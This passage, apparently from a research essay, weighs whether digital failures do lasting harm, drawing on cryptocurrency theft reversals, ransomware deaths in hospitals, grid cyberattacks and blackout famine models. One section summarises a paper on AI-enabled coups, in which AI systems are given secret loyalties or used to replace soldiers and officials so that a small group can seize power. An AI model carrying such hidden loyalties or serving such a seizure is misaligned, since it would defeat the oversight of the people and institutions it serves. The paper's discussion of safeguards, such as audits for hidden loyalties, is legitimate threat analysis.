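In *Bombs, brains, and science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger (2016) studied institutions more directly, using two shocks to German university science departments. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists after 1933, and Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings during the Second World War. Some departments lost people, some lost buildings, and some lost little of either, so Waldinger could compare how each kind of loss affected research.

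| Loss | Immediate fall in research output | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Persisted |
| 10 percent of buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | Disappeared |

Losing a tenth of its scientists initially reduced a department's output four times as much as losing a tenth of its buildings, and only the damage from losing scientists lasted. Departments that lost their star scientists did especially badly.

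This finding gives the skeptics some support, since a digital failure normally destroys neither people nor buildings. However, it may apply less well today, because modern science relies much more on expensive equipment, and Waldinger could not measure the loss of data.

But the dismissed scientists hadn't all died. Many continued their research abroad, where they were no help to the departments they had left. A digital failure can also scatter an organization's staff if it bankrupts the organization. KNP's drivers and St. Margaret's nurses all survived the attacks, but they had to find other jobs, and each month that passed made it harder to bring them back together.

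Longer outages are harder to recover from because unpaid staff may leave. Knight Capital still had its staff when the rescue money arrived, less than a week after the failure. A hospital that cannot pay its nurses for 14 weeks may restore its computers perfectly but no longer have enough staff to reopen a ward. In that case, paying people during the outage could help recovery as much as a good backup.

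### Public institutions

Of the five cases, St. Margaret's is the closest to the loss of a public institution, but it was a private organization with two hospitals and fewer than a hundred beds. DigiNotar's failure disrupted a whole government, but the institution that closed was DigiNotar itself, a supplier. The ministries and courts that lost data or services in Ukraine, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea all still exist.

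One reason is that the five organizations ended in ways that hardly apply to the state. A tax office doesn't go bankrupt when it falls behind with its paperwork, and citizens who distrust a court can't take their case to a competitor. A digital failure can still weaken public institutions for a long time, for example if experienced staff leave or people settle disputes by bribery because the courts have become too slow. This damage is easy to miss because the institution still formally exists.

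The clearest evidence for lasting harm would be a purely digital failure that hit most of a country's courts, hospitals or other providers of an essential function, and left that function far below its earlier level ten years later, while similar countries had no such decline. A full recovery from a failure of that size would support the skeptics much more strongly than many more bankruptcies of single firms.

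Researchers could learn a good deal sooner by copying Davis and Weinstein's method. They could spend ten years following several hundred hospitals hit by ransomware, alongside others that had been in similar financial health before the attacks. They should count closures and measure how many people in each area got treatment and how far they had to travel. If the attacked hospitals closed more often but local people were treated as much and as close to home as before, the lost hospitals' function would have proved replaceable. The most useful comparison would be between areas where one hospital was hit and areas where a shared supplier's failure brought down every hospital at once. If the second group took much longer to recover, or never did, past recoveries from single failures would be a poor guide to recovery from a national failure.

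## Whether those who gain from a failure can keep what they gained

When Knight Capital's software failed, its rival GETCO handled Knight's stocks and then merged with it within a year. Few people outside the two firms had reason to mind. But someone can also gain a fortune, a market or a government office from a failure, and repairing the software doesn't reverse that gain. People who expect lasting harm think some of these gains will last. Skeptics can reply that courts, voters and competitors usually undo the ones that matter.

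### From an outage to a lasting gain

Suppose a country's main port loses its booking software for two weeks. A shipping group that owns a smaller port nearby offers to take the stranded cargo, but only from exporters who sign ten-year contracts. Many sign because their fruit is rotting. When engineers restore the main port's software, every record is intact, but a third of the port's customers are now under contract with the smaller port.

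In this sequence, a disruption leads people to accept something they would normally refuse, or leaves them unable to stop something they would normally prevent. Somebody uses this opening to make a gain, then defends it once the system is working again.

Any of the steps can fail. If the software had been down for only a day, the exporters would have waited. If the port could have taken bookings by telephone, or several other ports had competed for the fruit, nobody could have demanded a ten-year contract. The shipping group also needed empty berths and a contract ready to sign, and most people who might profit from an outage aren't prepared for one. A court might also cancel contracts signed under that kind of pressure, and if it didn't, they would still expire after ten years.

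If each step had a one-in-four chance of succeeding, independently of the others, only one disruption in 256 would end in a defended gain. That is reassuring about any single outage. But a country with one serious disruption a year would have a chance of

1 − (255/256)^100 ≈ 32%

of at least one such gain in a century. These numbers are invented, and most of the gains would be small. For harm to a whole society, the last step matters most, because a gain that others can take back next year is only a temporary loss for them.

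### Ledgers that people can rewrite

Cryptocurrency is a useful case for studying whether thieves can keep what they steal. A cryptocurrency is digital money recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers copy and extend in batches called blocks. To move coins, an owner normally needs a private key, which is a long secret number. But the ledger also depends on the software its operators choose to run. If most of them install a version that ignores a theft, the theft disappears from the ledger they use. If some refuse, the ledger splits in two, which is one kind of fork. People can therefore often reverse a theft without the thief's cooperation, but they have to agree to do it.

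In August 2010, somebody used a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins in a system that is supposed to hold no more than 21 million. Bitcoin's developers published a corrected program within five hours of the discovery, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*. Many computers kept extending the faulty ledger, but the corrected one overtook it 53 blocks later, and the new coins ceased to exist.

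The next reversal was much more contentious. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, another blockchain. In June 2016 a thief drained about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth $50–60 million, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. The stolen coins sat in a program with a time delay that kept the thief from spending them, which gave others several weeks to argue about whether to reverse the theft. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post for the foundation that supports Ethereum, Wilcke (2016) wrote that no single entity could decide.

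On 20 July a new version of the software moved about 12 million ether, including coins that friendly hackers had rescued, to a program from which the fund's investors could withdraw their money. Buterin (2016) reported that day in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85 percent of miners, the operators who added new blocks, had adopted the change.

The others kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic. In a declaration of independence, Ethereum Classic supporters wrote that the blockchain "represents absolute truth" and that nobody should alter it. Buterin explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) that anyone who had owned ether before the split now had coins on both ledgers. The theft was therefore undone on the ledger most people use but still stands on Ethereum Classic.

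Nobody stole anything in the third case. In November 2017 a user called devops199 took ownership of code written by the company Parity, apparently by mistake, and then deleted it. Other people's wallets depended on that code, and Sophos quotes Parity's finding that the deletion blocked 513,774 ether in 587 of them. According to the law firm Proskauer, somebody had pointed out the flaw three months earlier, but Parity hadn't fixed it.

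The deleted code was never restored, though this should have been the easiest loss to reverse, since nobody would fight to keep the coins and the coins couldn't go anywhere. A proposal called *EIP-999* would have restored the code. Opponents in the online discussion argued that rescuing one company would set a precedent. If people could vote to return lost money, anyone who had lost enough would have a reason to bribe the voters. Others asked why Parity's customers should get their ether back when many people with smaller losses had waited longer. Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has ‘no intention of splitting Ethereum’ over 513,000 stranded ETH* reports that Parity eventually said it had no intention of splitting Ethereum over the matter.

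In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Within days they had converted some of it to other currencies and scattered it across thousands of addresses, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The analytics firm Elliptic estimated that they laundered more than $1 billion within six months, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea's Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing*. In August 2026, Bybit (2026) announced that investigators had recovered $48.4 million and that exchanges had frozen another $30.5 million, together about 5 percent of what the hackers took.

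Four months after the Bybit theft, a group called Predatory Sparrow took more than $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange, and threw it away (Weiss, 2025, *Pro-Israel group hacks Iranian crypto exchange for $90 million*). The group sent the coins to addresses that spelled out political messages. Elliptic told Infosecurity Magazine that no computer could have found the private keys to addresses like these, so the attackers couldn't return the money even if they wanted to.

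| Case | Where the coins were | Who bore the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin bug, 2010 | Three addresses | Every holder | Undone by the next day |
| The DAO, 2016 | Locked by a time delay | Investors in a very large fund | Undone on the main ledger |
| Parity, 2017 | Stuck in 587 wallets | Owners of those wallets | Not undone |
| Bybit, 2025 | Thousands of addresses | One exchange | About 5 percent recovered or frozen |
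| Nobitex, 2025 | Addresses without known keys | One exchange | Not undone |

### Why people reversed some losses and not others

Speed explains part of the pattern, because the DAO thief had to wait, whereas Bybit's thieves could pass coins to people who knew nothing about the theft. Restoring an earlier ledger to undo the Bybit theft would also have cancelled everybody else's transactions, as Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* points out. A gain becomes harder to reverse as innocent people come to depend on it, which is also why a court wouldn't give the couple in the earlier bank example their house.

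But speed can't explain the Parity case, where the coins didn't move for years. The better explanation is who had lost money. The bitcoin bug would have made every bitcoin worthless. The DAO held roughly 15 percent of all ether, so many of the people who had to agree to the reversal were investors in it or knew some. Parity's wallets held about half a percent of all ether. Most users would have gained nothing from a rescue, and would have had to accept a ledger that people could rewrite for a well-connected company.

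If this is right, people who have the technical means to correct a lasting injustice will do so only if the loss hurts enough of those who decide. A failure that ruined most of a society would probably hurt enough of them, but one that took the property of a small minority might not.

Five famous cases are a small sample, and attitudes have changed since 2017. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 losses from 2016 to 2026. They judged that in 601 of them, somebody could in theory have used emergency powers, such as freezing an account or halting a network. People did so in only 130 cases, or 22 percent. These accounted for $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion lost in the 601, so people were much more likely to act when a lot of money was at stake. Interventions often failed, though. In 52 cases they examined closely, most of the interventions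 came from small groups with special keys, and these contained 38 percent of the damage on average.

Small groups typically acted in about half an hour, but community votes took days or weeks. Some networks now combine the two. In May 2025, after thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network, the network's operators refused to process transactions from two addresses that held $162 million. Holders of 90.9 percent of the voting stake then approved returning the money. Cetus was a single exchange, like Bybit, so a victim doesn't need to be a large part of the network to recover money if somebody can stop the coins before thieves disperse them. One network operator interviewed for *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025) said that clawing back hacked funds, when possible, is the right thing to do.

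Taking stolen money from a thief doesn't always return it to the victim. In April 2026 thieves stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service, and left $71 million of it on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's Security Council, which can act if nine of its twelve members agree, moved those coins out of the thieves' reach without needing the thieves' key. Arbitrum's members then voted to send the coins to a relief fund for the theft. But a week before the vote, a US court order had restricted any transfer because people with old court judgments against North Korea also claimed the coins, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026).

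Those who reverse a gain can keep the power they used to do it. In the forum thread *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), several users praised the freeze but asked what would stop the council from doing the same in a less clear case. The council had shown that it could impersonate any account. Elem and Talmon describe a more encouraging example, in which StakeWise, another cryptocurrency service, used a special power to recover $20.7 million in November 2025, and its team then asked members to vote to remove that power.

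### Trades on an ordinary stock exchange

Stock exchanges face the same choice, with rules and a regulator to help. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, explains what happened. A large trader had used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts without regard to price, and other automated traders had then pulled out of the market. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The program seems to have worked as its users intended, so this was a digital failure only in a loose sense.

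That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices 60 percent or more away from those at 2:40 p.m., just before the worst of the crash. This undid more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Trades at less extreme prices stood. If a share had cost $40 at 2:40, a buyer who paid $16 had to give it back, while one who paid $17 could keep it and perhaps sell it for more than twice as much a few minutes later.

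The line was arbitrary, and the exchanges chose it after the event. But many buyers had already resold their shares or used them to balance other trades, which was a reason to leave most trades alone. Regulators later approved clearer thresholds, to be set in advance. When Knight's software went wrong in 2012, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six securities, and other investors kept their profits from the rest. Knight's loss lasted partly because regulators wanted people to be able to rely on completed trades.

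### A title business and a clinic

The Great Chicago Fire of October 1871 destroyed the Cook County courthouse and the official land records in it. Three private firms had saved their abstracts, the summaries of past sales and mortgages that they prepared for buyers. No firm had a complete set, but they pooled what they had, and together it was the best surviving index to who owned land in Chicago. In 1872 the Illinois legislature passed the Burnt Records Act, which let courts accept such abstracts as evidence and gave owners a way to prove their titles.

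The law made recovery possible, but it also made the firms' books more valuable. The firms' successors went into title insurance and by 1901 had combined into one company, Chicago Title and Trust, whose name survives in a large national insurer. In the 1890s Illinois created a competing public system in which the county guaranteed titles. It never displaced the private business, and the state abolished it about a century later.

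This looks like a gain that nobody reversed, although the fire explains only part of it. The firms were already selling abstracts before 1871 because the public records were hard to search, and Chicago's rapid growth would have brought them business anyway. Title insurance also came to dominate American cities that never lost their records. The fire probably influenced which companies led the Chicago market more than whether such companies existed. It was also a physical disaster, and its lasting effect was on one industry in one county. But a digital failure could give a private data company a similar advantage if the company held the only good copy of a public register.

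The sale of the Corvallis Clinic in Oregon is a more recent case with a digital cause. In February 2024, a cyberattack on Change Healthcare stopped many American clinics from getting paid. Change belongs to Optum, a part of UnitedHealth that was also trying to buy the clinic. Oregon normally reviews such sales for their effects on patients. In March, after the clinic said it was running out of money, the Oregon Health Authority approved the sale under an emergency exemption for deals needed to keep a provider solvent. The attack on one part of UnitedHealth had therefore helped another part avoid a full review.

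However, the clinic and Optum had agreed on the sale and asked for approval before the attack, and the clinic already had financial problems. The state might well have approved the sale after an ordinary review, perhaps with conditions. The attack also cost UnitedHealth more than a billion dollars, so the company had no reason to welcome it. The failure removed time for the public and the regulator to object. Oregon's legislature could still restrain the new owner, and in 2025 it passed a law that limits outside companies' control of medical practices, but the law did not undo the sale.

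Competitors also gained, because some of Change's customers switched to other payment processors during the outage. The skeptics are right that competition can stop a damaged company's owner from profiting, but it is less effective in a town with one large clinic, where patients can't easily go elsewhere.

### Emergency powers that outlast emergencies

Governments also make gains in emergencies, and historians have far more evidence about these. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the US government grew through a ratchet. It took on new powers in each world war and in the Great Depression, and later gave up many but not all of them. The top federal income tax rate, for example, rose from 7 percent before the First World War to 77 percent in 1918, then fell only to about 25 percent in the 1920s.

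Higgs thought that crises also changed what people expected of government, which made the old limits harder to restore. Other explanations are possible, since governments grew in many rich countries as voters asked for pensions and schools. The ratchet concerns the size of the state rather than who controls it, and Americans continued to vote presidents out of office as the state grew.

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied emergency rules across many countries in *Emergencies* (2022). After adjusting for the severity of each natural disaster, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages, although they had expected stronger emergency powers to save lives. Their preferred explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where it was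 easier to declare an emergency.

*Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This does not prove that the emergency powers caused the erosion. Countries with weak institutions may be more likely both to declare emergencies and to lose their freedoms, and a government that already wants more power may look for a reason to declare an emergency.

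Emergencies can also become routine without a coup. Elem and Talmon mention that Israel has repeatedly renewed the state of emergency it declared in 1948, partly because other laws came to depend on it. But most governments gave up the special powers they took during the COVID-19 pandemic. The research supports the claim that some powers outlast their original purpose, but not that emergencies typically end in permanent rule by whoever declared them.

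Most of this evidence comes from wars, disasters and terrorism. The best-known digital case is Costa Rica, where President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency in May 2022 after ransomware disabled much of the government. The country's next presidential election still took place on schedule in February 2026.

### Seizing power with AI

Anyone who seizes power illegally still depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this dependence by doing the soldiers' and officials' work.

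They describe three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Somebody at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which would go unnoticed as the army and the government adopted them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems much better than everyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. Such a group could perhaps overpower a state even if the state's own forces still obeyed its laws.

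Of the four steps, AI would help with the gain and its defence. The president in the voter-roll example might need only a weekend to do what would otherwise take a month, because loyal AI systems could draft the decrees and run the ministries. Afterwards, fewer people could change sides. If this argument is correct, the record of failed coups is too reassuring, since many failed because somebody refused to cooperate.

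The argument has clear weak points. A group would have only a small advantage if other companies and governments had AI systems nearly as good. Secret loyalties in AI systems would have to survive inspection and work the first time anyone used them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for both, including audits for hidden loyalties and rules that give several parties access to the most capable systems.

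They also mostly describe a deliberate plot in which the software does what the plotters want, which isn't a digital failure. A failure would matter if it gave the plotters their opportunity, for instance if a cyberattack led a government to let one leader's AI systems run the police and the army until order returned. No such coup has happened, so this is a reason to expect future gains to be harder to reverse, not evidence that one has lasted.

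### Has a digital failure ever entrenched a government?

The skeptics can point to several gains that institutions have undone. An English court ordered the company behind a cryptocurrency application to exploit a flaw in its own program and take back assets from a $320 million theft, according to Travers Smith. Institutions can also act much faster, as they did in South Korea. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, he sent soldiers to the election commission and later justified this partly by claiming that its computers were vulnerable to hackers, although no digital failure had occurred. Parliament voted down the decree within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

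The closest case to a stolen presidency is probably Honduras in 2017. The opposition candidate, Salvador Nasralla, led by about five percentage points with more than half the votes counted. Updates then slowed, and the counting system went down for several hours. President Juan Orlando Hernández overtook Nasralla and won by about 1.5 points. The government's critics suspected the outage had covered up fraud, while the electoral authorities blamed a technical fault. The head of the Organization of American States found the process so irregular that he called for a new election, which never took place.

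Nobody has shown that the outage changed the result. The votes counted later could have shifted toward Hernández for ordinary reasons, and any fraud might have succeeded even if the computers had kept running. Even if the critics are right, the gain lasted one presidential term. Hernández's party lost the next election, and he left office in January 2022.

No known digital failure has entrenched a government so firmly that later people could not remove it. The most durable gains from digital attacks may be those of a state that was already entrenched. North Korean groups have stolen more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency, according to the Elliptic analysis, and many people believe the money supports the country's nuclear weapons and missiles. Bybit has sued North Korea in a US court, but it can collect on a judgment only from money that passes through places where others can seize it. The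 Kim family had already ruled for more than 75 years when Bybit was robbed, so the theft did not put the regime in power, but it may help the family stay there.

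## Whether a long digital outage stays digital

Stolen coins and erased files exist only in computers, but people also depend on computers for heat, light and medical care. A long enough outage can therefore kill people or ruin equipment. Some people who worry about cyberattacks think this is the only way a digital failure could do permanent harm, because people can usually repair software. Skeptics can reply, as they could about the postponed election, that such harm is no longer purely digital.

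### What each side gains from its definition

Suppose malware erases the control computers of a city's heating plant in January. Engineers reload the software and restart the plant after four days. By then pipes have frozen and burst in thousands of flats, and twelve people have died of cold.

Under the skeptics' narrow definition, the digital failure lasted four days, engineers repaired all of it, and the cold caused the twelve deaths. The broader definition requires only the first damage to be digital, so it includes those deaths in the harm caused by the failure.

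The narrow definition keeps the claim true and useful to engineers, since reloading the software took four days regardless of the weather, but it makes the claim much less relevant to a city deciding whether to buy a backup boiler.

Under the broader definition, the other side can cite examples of permanence that nobody can dispute, but a single death would be enough to count. The deaths in the example depended not only on the malware but also on the frost, the age of the pipes and whether neighbours checked on one another. The more such conditions a harm depends on, the less we can learn from it about software.

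Neither definition shows how much physical harm digital failures have done, or how quickly that harm would grow in a longer outage.

### Deaths in hospitals

The best evidence on deaths comes from the United States. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 ransomware attacks that hit 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 and linked them to payment records from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65.

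The researchers compared the death rate of patients who were already in hospital on the day staff discovered an attack with that of patients whose stays had ended in the previous five weeks. The first group would have been sicker even without an attack, because sicker patients stay longer and are therefore more likely to be in hospital on any given day. To estimate the attack's effect, they subtracted the same gap in death rates at comparison hospitals.

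| Attacks studied | Comparison hospitals | Rise in hospital death rate | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 74 | Others in the same state | 0.77 percentage points | 20.7% |
| All 74 | Hospitals attacked later | 1.2 percentage points | 36.0% |
| The 31 most severe | Either group | 1.28–1.87 percentage points | 35.9–55.3% |

About three in every 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die there, and about four do during an attack (SecureWorld, 2024). The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years, well under one per attacked hospital. The true number of deaths is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out most younger patients.

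The 0.77-point difference is quite uncertain, because chance alone would produce one that large about 7 percent of the time if attacks had no effect, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff. Neprash and colleagues reported a rise of 34 to 38 percent in the version they published in 2026, according to the abstract on the blog Marginal Revolution.

The working paper also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. This may be because some of the patients who died during the attacks were so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway, or because an effect this small is hard to detect among the larger number of deaths over a longer period.

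Nearby hospitals limited the harm by taking in nearly all the patients displaced from the attacked hospitals, where emergency visits fell sharply. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at those nearby hospitals. Patient numbers at the attacked hospitals recovered within about three weeks, although a few later closed for good, as St. Margaret's did.

A British case shows how hard it is to attribute a death to a cyberattack. In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The two worst-affected hospital groups postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. Staff could not match donated blood to patients, so they gave everyone type O, which contributed to a national shortage.

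One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* reports that the hospital's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. According to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025), health officials had never before publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death. The Independent reports that officials also confirmed harm to 170 patients.

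A contributing factor is weaker than a cause in the European Commission's sense, which requires that the death would not have happened without the attack. The American study avoids having to prove this for each death by comparing large groups, though it can't identify which patients the attacks killed.

These deaths are permanent and followed from damage to software, so the claim that people always repair digital failures is false on the broader definition. But they are very far from altering the course of a society. To cause deaths on that scale, an outage would probably have to hit most hospitals at once, leaving patients nowhere else to go, or cut off something everyone needs, such as electricity.

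### Equipment that software disabled

Software can also leave equipment unusable. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into a satellite internet network run for the American company Viasat and sent commands that overwrote data in customers' modems. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe went offline. About a fifth of the German wind turbines operated by Enercon could no longer be controlled remotely, according to Aerospace America.

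Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) states that the modems disabled in the attack were "not permanently unusable" and that a factory reset could fully restore them. But they were in people's homes, and many could no longer receive fixes over the air, so sending replacements was often quicker. By 30 March, 34 days after the attack, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 to its distributors.

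Viasat repaired the digital damage by physically replacing modems, which went quickly because modems are small and cheap and the company had plenty of them. If the same attack had disabled a device that a factory makes to order, customers might have waited much longer for a replacement, even though the old one was physically undamaged.

The attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 came closer to that problem. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms during a spell of cold and snow, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that investigates such attacks. The attackers disabled controllers that let grid operators supervise the farms remotely. The farms kept generating electricity, and analyses indicated that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped. Security software blocked data-wiping malware at a large plant that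 heats the homes of nearly half a million customers.

In August 2026 the same team at CERT Polska published *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, which describes an attack on a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Operators began restoring the controllers from backups while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or power. One controller would not start even after a factory reset, and laboratory staff could not recover any data from it. The report gives no replacement time for that controller.

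Software can also damage physical equipment. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is thought to have wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by making them spin at the wrong speeds. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Physical damage from cyberattacks has been rare.

Large power transformers are probably the most worrying targets. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) reports that manufacturers often build them to order, which currently takes 12 to 24 months. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a scenario in which losing nine of them could cause widespread outages in the United States. If malware could destroy many transformers at once, engineers might restore the grid's software within days but wait more than a year for replacement transformers.

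### A world without electricity

Several researchers have modelled what would happen if electricity failed across the world. Moersdorf's group looked at corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57 percent of the calories people eat. Using data from farmland around the world, they estimated how yields depend on fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. The model has the form

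ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ,

where each x is one of these factors and each β is the estimated strength of its effect. Because the model uses logarithms, losses multiply. If losing fertilizer cut a field's yield by 30 percent and losing machinery cut it by 20 percent, the farmer would be left with 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of the old harvest.

The researchers then removed the farm inputs that a world without industry could no longer supply. In the first year, electric irrigation pumps stop and fertilizer and pesticide use falls by about 90 percent, but farmers still have enough diesel for their tractors. From the second year the stocks are gone, and farmers rely on draft animals and manure.

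| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Some heavily industrialized farming regions, including much of Central Europe, could lose up to 75 percent. Most African countries would lose less because their farmers already use fewer industrial inputs.

The model oddly predicts that rice yields would rise if farmers stopped using pesticides. It also leaves out improved seed varieties, so it probably underestimates the losses, and it assumes that people could still transport some food and supplies. More fundamentally, it compares places that use different amounts of fertilizer and machinery today. A farmer in Iowa who had just lost a tractor would have neither the oxen nor the experience of a Kenyan farmer who has always worked with oxen.

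*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses these yields to estimate that most countries would lose 25 to 50 percent of their imports of the main staple crops. The calculation assumes that each country's exports fall in proportion to its harvest. Governments facing hunger at home might well stop exporting altogether, and countries that depend on imports would then lose far more.

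Smaller harvests need not cause a proportional amount of starvation, because much of today's corn and soy feeds animals and people could eat it instead. Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* that non-industrial methods could feed everyone on Earth several times over. This would require people to organize well without telephones.

All of this work assumes that the power is already out. Moersdorf's group lists a globally coordinated cyberattack as one possible cause, along with solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions and an extreme pandemic. The model would give the same yields for any of them, so it provides no evidence that a cyberattack could cause such a blackout or make it last into a second year.

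### How long the power would have to stay off

Whether a blackout causes famine may depend on how long it lasts. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, modelled how a blackout would affect food supplies through fuel, transport, the internet and the workforce, and checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. They found that if a severe cyberattack hit the US grid and power returned within weeks or months, much less food would reach people, but fair distribution might prevent famine. If a nuclear explosion in the upper atmosphere caused the blackout and recovery took a year, famine could be widespread.

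So a digital cause would probably have to keep the power off for many months. No recorded attack has come close. The largest successful attack on a power grid, in Ukraine in 2015, caused the loss of at most about 1.4 million person-hours of electricity (people affected times hours without power). GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that for an attack to cause $100 billion in losses, it would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as many as in Ukraine, and even that blackout would end long before farmers ran out of diesel.

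GovAI, a research organization, found no single technical obstacle to such an attack. The main difficulty would be coordinating many kinds of skilled work against dozens or hundreds of targets. An attack costing $10 billion looked considerably easier.

Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, argues that spreading power generation over many small sites, such as wind and solar farms, forces attackers to hit far more of them. This is right if the sites are independent, but CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse the same passwords at several sites. In Poland, attackers hit at least 30 sites in one day.

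An outage could last much longer than the original damage if engineers had trouble restarting the grid. Operators need communications to coordinate restarting power stations, and the communications network needs power. *Talking After Lights Out* (2021), which proposes a temporary network for this situation, warns that other critical facilities will start to shut down if operators don't restore the grid within a few days. Engineers can prepare for a difficult restart with batteries, generators and radios.

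Attackers could also try to break systems as fast as engineers repair them. If they disable a fraction *a* of the working sites each week, and engineers restore a fraction *r* of the broken ones, the share out of action settles at

a ÷ (a + r).

In an invented example, if engineers restore half of the grid's broken sites each week, attackers who disable 5 percent of the working sites each week will keep only about 9 percent of all sites down. To keep half of them down, the attackers would have to disable half of the working sites every week, and keep finding new ways in as engineers closed the old ones. But if missing parts or exhausted crews slowed repairs to 5 percent a week, disabling 5 percent of the working sites each week would be enough to keep half of all sites down. A long digital outage therefore seems to depend at least as much on slowing repair as on doing damage.

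In 2022 Russia tried to cause a long blackout in Ukraine, and got much further with explosives than with software. In April, Russian hackers prepared an attack on the grid with malware meant to hinder the restoration of power. The attack could have cut off two million people, but it failed. In November, missiles and other conventional strikes left 4.5 million people without electricity.

### Blackouts and unrest

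A shorter blackout could still do lasting harm if it set off riots that brought down a government. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, considers this unlikely. Of 873 state-linked cyber operations recorded between 2005 and 2023, only eight involved sabotage or the destruction of data at energy facilities. No cyberattack has caused a mass blackout followed by unrest, so he looks at blackouts with other causes.

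In 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, many for more than a day. There was little looting, and some New Yorkers held street parties. Hurricane Ida caused a long blackout in Louisiana during extreme heat and a pandemic, a year after another major hurricane, but there were no riots.

The best-known exception is the 1977 New York blackout, which lasted 25 hours. Unrest may have caused as much as 80 percent of the economic damage. A similar blackout in 1965 passed peacefully. Johansmeyer concludes that existing grievances matter more than a blackout's length or size. He found only 22 cases of unrest after disasters worldwide since 1970, although earlier researchers counted 176 and 225.

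The argument is convincing for blackouts of a few days in rich countries but much weaker for longer ones. Only 34 major blackouts between 1965 and 2015 lasted more than 100 hours, and people in Louisiana knew that crews and supplies were coming from other states. In a national blackout there might be nobody to send them. If people's reactions depend on their grievances, a society as distrustful as the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario might also react very differently from New Yorkers in 2003.

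Johansmeyer also uses the 2003 blackout to question a 2015 scenario from Lloyd's, in which 93 million people lose power at a cost of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. The 2003 blackout cost less than $10 billion, and he doubts that affecting twice as many people could cost 24 times as much. But in the Lloyd's scenario, malware physically damages 50 generators, and some areas have no power for weeks. The longer outage could account for much of the difference in cost.

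Hurricane Ida caused permanent harm even though no riots followed. More than 80 people died because of it, some of them from the heat.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

Even if a digital failure caused a global collapse despite these obstacles, the collapse would be permanent only if the survivors could never rebuild.

Ord thinks the survivors of a collapse could probably rebuild civilization. In *The Precipice*, he points out that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans without ending European civilization, and that isolated peoples have built civilizations independently at least seven times. Survivors would also have domesticated crops and animals, reusable metal from ruined cities, and the knowledge that an industrial society is possible, all of which the first builders lacked.

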